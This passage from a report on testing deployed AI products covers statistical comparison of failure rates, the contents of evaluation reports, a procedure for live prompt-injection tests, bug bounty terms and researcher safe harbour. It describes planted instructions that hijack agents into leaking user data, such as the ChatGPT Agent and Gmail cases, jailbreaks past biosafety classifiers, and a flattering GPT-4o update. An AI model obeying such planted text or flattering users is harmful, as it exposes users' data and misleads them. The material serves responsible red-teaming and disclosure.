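0.04 ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97/400 + 0.07 × 0.93/400) ≈ 0.04 ± 0.03

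The product's failure rate is therefore probably between 1 and 7 points higher than the snapshot's. That interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But its size is still very uncertain, so she shouldn't report that the product is "more than twice as bad" as if she had measured this precisely.

Checking whether the two versions' separate intervals overlap would be a mistake. By one standard method, the intervals run from about 1.7% to 5.2% for the snapshot and from 4.9% to 9.9% for the product. They overlap slightly, even though the direct comparison shows a difference.

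This calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, that the tester used the same mix of tasks, scoring and number of retries for both versions, and that neither version changed during the test. To reduce the effect of an unannounced update, she can alternate between the versions rather than test one this week and the other next week.

Repeated prompts again weaken the evidence. Suppose each set of 400 trials consists of 40 prompts run ten times each, with different prompts for the two versions. If results from the same prompt are moderately correlated (0.3), the interval for the difference widens to roughly −2 to 10 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Using the same prompts for both versions and comparing results prompt by prompt would usually give a more precise estimate.

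She should also say how many comparisons she made. If she compares 20 kinds of behaviour, and the two versions don't really differ in any of them, there is still about a 64% chance that at least one interval will exclude zero.

If the interval does include zero, the two versions may still differ. With 12 failures on the snapshot and 16 on the product, it would run from about −1.5 to 3.5 points, so the product might be slightly safer or might fail about twice as often. A tester who wants to claim that a snapshot is a good substitute should decide beforehand how large a difference she would tolerate, then run enough trials to rule out a larger one.

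To find out why the product is worse, she can add its parts to the snapshot one at a time, starting with the standing instructions or a browser. If the failure rate rises from 3% to nearly 7% when she adds the browser, the browser probably accounts for most of the gap. Some parts, such as the provider's filters, may be available only in the product, so she may never get a full explanation.

### What the report should state

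OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluation reports describe the claim, tasks, tested system, budget, methods and validity checks. A reader who wants to apply the results to a product needs a few further details. The report should include:

- The claim and the exact product it concerns, such as ChatGPT on the web or the model through the API.
- The version, and what happened to it afterwards. The report should say whether the company kept training the model and which tests the evaluator repeated on the released version.
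- Every known difference from the product in instructions, filters, routing, tools and memory. If the evaluator doesn't know whether something differed, the report should say so.
- The tasks and the people they represent, including languages, conversation lengths and how much skill and persistence the simulated attacker had.
- The harness and budget, with the number of attempts, the tokens, time and cost, and whether performance was still improving when the test ended.
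- The number of failures, runs and distinct prompts, along with the uncertainty and how reliably the evaluator could detect a failure.
- The checks for cheating, refusals, faulty tasks, signs of suspicion, and answers that the model could have memorised or looked up. If confirmed cases changed the score, the report should give it both ways.
- Limits on what the evaluator could see or publish.
- The date, and the changes that would make the conclusion out of date.

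Evaluators seem especially likely to leave out the last item, because it makes a finished report look temporary. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes the model or the software around it. They recommend listing the conditions each finding depends on and having the finding lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, while automated checks would monitor for smaller changes. Outsiders can't see many of those changes, so the provider would have to report them.

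For the browsing assistant, a good summary would report no leaks in 1,000 runs, with 20 runs on each of 50 page wordings. It would put the upper bound on the leak rate at 0.3% if the runs are independent and nearly 6% if the results depend entirely on the wording. It would also say that the tester used a dated snapshot with the product's standing instructions but without its memory or confirmation step, and hadn't repeated the test on the public version. A customer who keeps memory switched on would then know that the test didn't cover the assistant as she uses it.

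## Testing the live service with the least risk

Simulations and snapshots leave some questions open, and a tester can settle these only on the product that customers use. They mostly concern four things:

- Interactions between features. Check Point, a security firm, found that a planted instruction could make one person's ChatGPT session fetch data from a connected Gmail account and pass it to a different ChatGPT account, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026). A bare model in a harness has no second account to pass anything to.
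- Account and session security, such as whether an assistant can still act on a website after its user has signed out.
- Filters as the provider has set them up. UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse from end to end and found ways for malicious content to enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed these by changing the product's configuration, so a test of the classifiers alone could have missed them.
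- Failures that appear only at scale. If an assistant mixes up two customers' files once in a million sessions, an outsider will almost certainly never see it, and she would have to flood the service to look for it.

### The flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, described earlier, shows why testing should cover the whole product. The attack needed both a hijack of the agent and two ordinary software flaws to reach the agent's computer and the websites the user was logged in to.

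Someone testing only the model might have found that an attacker could hijack it. But she couldn't have seen what the hijack made possible, because her harness would have had no remote computer to take over and no logged-in websites. A security specialist who examined only the software would probably have dismissed the two flaws, as CAISI did at first. CAISI's team had expertise in both AI and software security, and it used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

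CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI fixed a different product flaw four days after Zenity, a security firm, disclosed it.

CAISI needed the complete product, including the remote computer and the logins, but it didn't strictly need a service with real customers on it. OpenAI could in principle have supplied a private copy before release, which would have kept customers from using a vulnerable product during the test. Few outsiders are offered such a copy, so most have to use the live service.

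### A procedure for a live test

Suppose the tester in the earlier example has found a few web page wordings that make a simulated browsing assistant disclose its user's address, and she now wants to know whether they work on the real product. The providers' rules and the accidents described earlier suggest seven steps.

1. Get permission in writing. The published rules of a bug bounty can serve as permission if the test clearly falls within them. As of November 2025, the rules of OpenAI's security bounty authorised any testing that complied with them, and took precedence over other agreements in a conflict. If the rules don't clearly cover her plan, she should describe it to the provider and wait for an answer. Other companies' systems need separate attention. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Bug Bounty, it required anyone testing connections to outside tools to follow the third parties'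 terms of service.

2. Use accounts and data she owns. She can open one account to play the attacker and another, filled with invented mail, to play the victim. OpenAI's safety bounty requires victims to be test accounts that belong to the researcher, and forbids tests that put real accounts at risk, as ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports. Her own contacts should stay out of both accounts, since an assistant that goes wrong may write to them. Anthropic's security bounty also requires researchers to register with a HackerOne email address and put their HackerOne name in their requests, which helps the company match odd traffic to a report.

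3. Plant a harmless marker where no one else's assistant will read it. The hidden text could ask the assistant to open a link on her own server that contains a random code and the invented address. A private document or mailbox is the safest place for it. If the text has to be on the web, she can use an unlisted page with a long random address and give that address only to her own assistant. Labelling the text as a test doesn't stop another assistant from obeying it.

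4. Limit the volume. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) rules out tools that generate substantial traffic, and she rarely needs many runs anyway. OpenAI's safety bounty requires a hijack to work at least half the time. An attack with a true success rate of 75% will succeed in at least 10 of 20 attempts more than 99% of the time. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, so it would have reached 10 out of 20 in only about 59% of such trials. A borderline attack needs more attempts, which she can spread over several days.

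5. Stop at the first proof. Anthropic's policy tells researchers not to exploit a flaw further than they need to in order to prove that it exists. Once the code reaches her server, she has that proof, and any repeats should involve only her own two accounts. If a stranger's data appears, OpenAI's rules require her to stop, report it immediately and delete all copies. Stopping early has a cost, because CAISI learned how serious its two flaws were only by continuing to work on them. An outsider in that position should report what she has and ask for permission to try combining the flaws.

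6. Delete what she planted. This includes the page, any shared documents or calendar entries, and whatever the assistant saved in its memory. She should also revoke the permissions she gave the assistant, then open a new session and check that the marker doesn't reappear. She can keep her logs as evidence as long as they contain only invented data.

7. Report privately. The report should give the steps, the time of each attempt and any plans to publish. Developers also need to know the model, its version, the tester's location and whether she used the website, the API or another company's product, according to Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*. Most of the reporting forms they studied ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

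Finding the right recipient can be harder than writing the report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields and that only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Anthropic's pages, for example, give two different email addresses for jailbreaks, and the company has a separate form for universal jailbreaks that concern biological threats.

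If a flaw affects several companies' products, Anthropic asks researchers to report it to each company separately, because recipients don't usually pass reports on. Longpre and colleagues built an open-source tool, also called FLARE-AI, that turns one submission into a standard report and can send it to several organisations. They designed it after consulting 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

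Some material is illegal to possess or share whatever the reason, most obviously sexual images of children. Only one of the 12 systems had instructions on how people filing reports should handle it. A tester shouldn't try to produce such images as proof, and if a model generates one unexpectedly, she should get legal advice before saving it or attaching it to a report.

### What the bug bounties pay for

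Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get forbidden answers across a wide range of questions. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, mostly covers agents that outsiders can hijack. It follows the rules of the company's security bounty, with some additions, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it was turning an earlier bounty for biology jailbreaks into a continuing private programme.

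| | Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | OpenAI Bio Bounty Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Universal jailbreaks that get detailed information on biological threats past Anthropic's classifiers | Hijacked agents that leak data or do harm; exposure of OpenAI's proprietary information; ways around account restrictions | Universal jailbreaks that defeat OpenAI's set biosafety challenge |
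| Who can take part | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | The public, through the Bugcrowd platform | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts, with an existing ChatGPT account |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | Up to $7,500 | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak; possibly less for a partial one |
| Confidentiality | Non-disclosure agreement | Details stay confidential until OpenAI authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days | Non-disclosure agreement |
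| What is forbidden or excluded | Using the free test model for anything except authorised red-teaming; software flaws go to the security bounty | Putting real accounts at risk; jailbreaks are out of scope | Jailbreaks outside the challenge earn nothing |

Anthropic gives participants free access to a test version of its most advanced live model, with the same classifiers, and a set of harmful biological questions. A jailbreak has to get the model to answer these in detail. This is a low-risk way to test the classifiers as deployed, because the tester needs no victim, mailbox or web page. However, a result from the test version may not hold for an app with memory and tools.

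Participants in the model bounty may say that they took part, but they can't publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's express consent, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may use and publish their data indefinitely. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. A doctoral student who needs a publishable result from the bounty should settle whether Anthropic will consent before joining.

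OpenAI's safety bounty accepts some tests that its usage policies would otherwise forbid. For example, the policies ban tricking a model into revealing protected reasoning, but the bounty pays for reports of outputs that expose proprietary information about reasoning.

Requiring a hijack to work half the time makes reports easier to verify, but it excludes some serious flaws. If 10,000 assistants read a planted page that hijacks only one in 20, about 500 users will still lose data. Under the terms of the announcement, OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix, so a well-documented report of a rarer failure may still be worth sending.

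Neither company offers a standing public reward for ordinary jailbreaks. According to the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, model safety problems are rarely separate bugs that someone can fix directly, and they often require substantial research. This is a good reason not to pay for each jailbreak, but it doesn't justify putting a researcher's account at risk for looking for them.

Anthropic's security bounty also does less than it could to encourage early testing. It classes flaws in research previews and betas as "non-core" for the first month after release, which probably means smaller rewards. Anthropic may expect a new feature to have many flaws that its staff are already fixing, but outside reports made in that month could protect more future users than later reports would.

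### The case for a safe harbour

Researchers whose work isn't covered by a bounty risk having their accounts suspended or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator plagiarised other people's work. In the United States, a company could also sue under laws against unauthorised access to computers or bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. OpenAI had already argued in court that the New York Times's research into its model amounted to hacking.

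The evidence of a wider effect on research is weaker. It comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who described researchers choosing milder attacks to avoid trouble or sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts. The paper acknowledges that this sample leaves out anyone who gave up on safety research, so it may understate the problem.

The paper asks companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts, and would reinstate any account it suspended by mistake, following a transparent appeal. In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, avoid harming users, and keep any flaw they find confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The paper considers it essential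 that the company not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith.

Its 2025 successor, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argues for better disclosure of flaws that outsiders find. Longpre and colleagues cite it when they say that AI flaw reporting is neither streamlined nor compatible between organisations, a problem their tool is meant to address. HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations behind its safe harbour for AI research.

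Providers worry that attackers would pose as researchers. The 2024 paper argues that protection should depend on what a person did, which a company or court can examine afterwards. Someone who misused the model would not qualify and could still face legal action. This argument is convincing for lawsuits, because they are brought after the event.

It is less convincing about suspensions. While someone is developing a jailbreak, a researcher's prompts may look much the same to the provider as an attacker's, and if the provider waits to find out who is sending them, an attacker may already have the answer he wanted. By the end of UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, finding a universal jailbreak set off so many moderation flags that OpenAI expected an ordinary attacker to be banned. An ordinary researcher would probably be banned too. UK AISI could continue because OpenAI had switched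 off bans for its tests.

The paper suggests that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, give them access through traceable keys and take responsibility for any misuse. A company that won't share the decision about who gets access could offer a transparent appeals process instead. Advance vetting seems better for research on biological weapons, where a single answer can do lasting harm. For research on flattery or bias, an appeal is probably enough, as long as the company replies before the delay ruins the study.

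Brundage and colleagues also want protection from lawsuits and suspensions. They would make it conditional on responsible disclosure and deny it to people who misuse sensitive information. Companies could promise this by contract without waiting for legislation.

### Who offers protection now

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Some researchers now have partial protection, but the details differ.

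The November 2025 version of OpenAI's security bounty rules extends safe harbour to research on "model issues", even though the programme pays nothing for jailbreaks. Researchers lose this protection if they use threats or extortion, and they have to follow the rules on accounts, data and confidentiality. It isn't clear how this protection fits with OpenAI's later ban on "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI says the bounty rules take precedence over other agreements, but a cautious tester would still ask it to confirm this.

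Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its Responsible Disclosure Policy, but it alone decides who acted in good faith, and the promise doesn't mention suspensions. The policy also excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, so anyone who wants to jailbreak Claude needs separate authorisation, such as a place in the model bounty.

HackerOne (2026) launched its safe harbour for AI research in January, and companies that run programmes on its platform can choose to adopt it. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* waives conflicting terms of service to a limited extent and promises not to sue or report researchers for good-faith work, including bypassing technical protections. If someone else sues, the company will confirm on request that the research was in good faith. HackerOne advises companies not to decide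 unilaterally what counts as good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. The statement is closer to the 2024 proposal than Anthropic's policy is, though it doesn't explicitly commit companies to keeping researchers' accounts open. Adopting it also doesn't widen a programme's scope, so testers have to check both that the company has adopted the statement and that their work is in scope.

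None of these promises binds prosecutors. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that good-faith security research should not lead to charges. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

### What only the provider can do

The provider controls who gets a new version and can monitor how people use it, so it can look for rare failures that no outsider would see. It can give the version to its own staff, then release it to a small share of customers, watch for problems and restore the old version if necessary.

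Staff can describe faults in detail, and the company can tell them what they are using. But staff know the product unusually well and may use it mostly for their own work, so they are unlikely to discover how it responds to a customer in distress.

A staged release reaches a wider range of people while limiting the damage. Suppose a product handles 10 million sessions a day, a new version leaks data in one session in 10,000, and one victim in 20 notices and complains. After the first complaint, the company needs a day to find the cause and restore the old version.

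| | Release to 1% of sessions | Release to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks per day | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average wait for the first complaint | 2 days | About half an hour |
| Average number of leaks by the first complaint | 20 | 20 |
| Further leaks before the company restores the old version | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total | 30 | 1,020 |

The company learns of the fault after about 20 leaks either way, but the staged release helps because far fewer leaks occur while the company is responding. The staged release also has to last long enough for someone to complain. With an average of one complaint every two days, a one-day trial would produce no complaint about 61% of the time, and the company might then release the faulty version to everyone. A week-long trial would miss the fault only about 3% of the time.

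Automatic monitoring can find faults that customers don't notice. Anthropic reports that it regularly updates its detection methods, including classifiers, based on how people use its models. But monitoring only catches what the company has decided to look for, as OpenAI found when its trial of the flattering GPT-4o update produced good results. Monitoring may also require the company to examine private conversations. Restoring the old version stops further harm, but it can't undo the leak of an address or recall an email the assistant has already sent.

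### Whether customers should have a choice

Customers in a staged release often don't know they are in one, so they can't watch for faults or avoid using the new version for important work. University researchers running a similar trial would normally need an ethics review and often the participants' consent, whereas a company changing its own product usually relies on its terms of service. Few customers read those terms closely enough to learn that they may receive a version the company is still testing.

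The usual reply is that releasing an untested version to everyone exposes more people, who haven't agreed to the risk either. In the example, it would cause 1,020 leaks instead of 30. This is a strong argument for staging a release that is going to happen anyway. It doesn't justify keeping the trial secret, because the company could tell the 1% about it and let them switch back without exposing anyone else. It also doesn't excuse skipping tests on invented data, which might have found the leak before the trial.

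Telling customers that they have a new version may make them look harder for faults, which helps find leaks but makes comparisons with the old version less reliable. Asking for volunteers, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o update, deals with consent more fully. But volunteers are likely to be more experienced and enthusiastic than other customers, so a company would still need a trial among ordinary customers to find out how the product works for them.

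A notice to customers doesn't protect a stranger who receives an email from the assistant. Companies could reduce that risk by making the assistant ask for confirmation before it contacts anyone, and by not letting it send messages until the last stage of the release.
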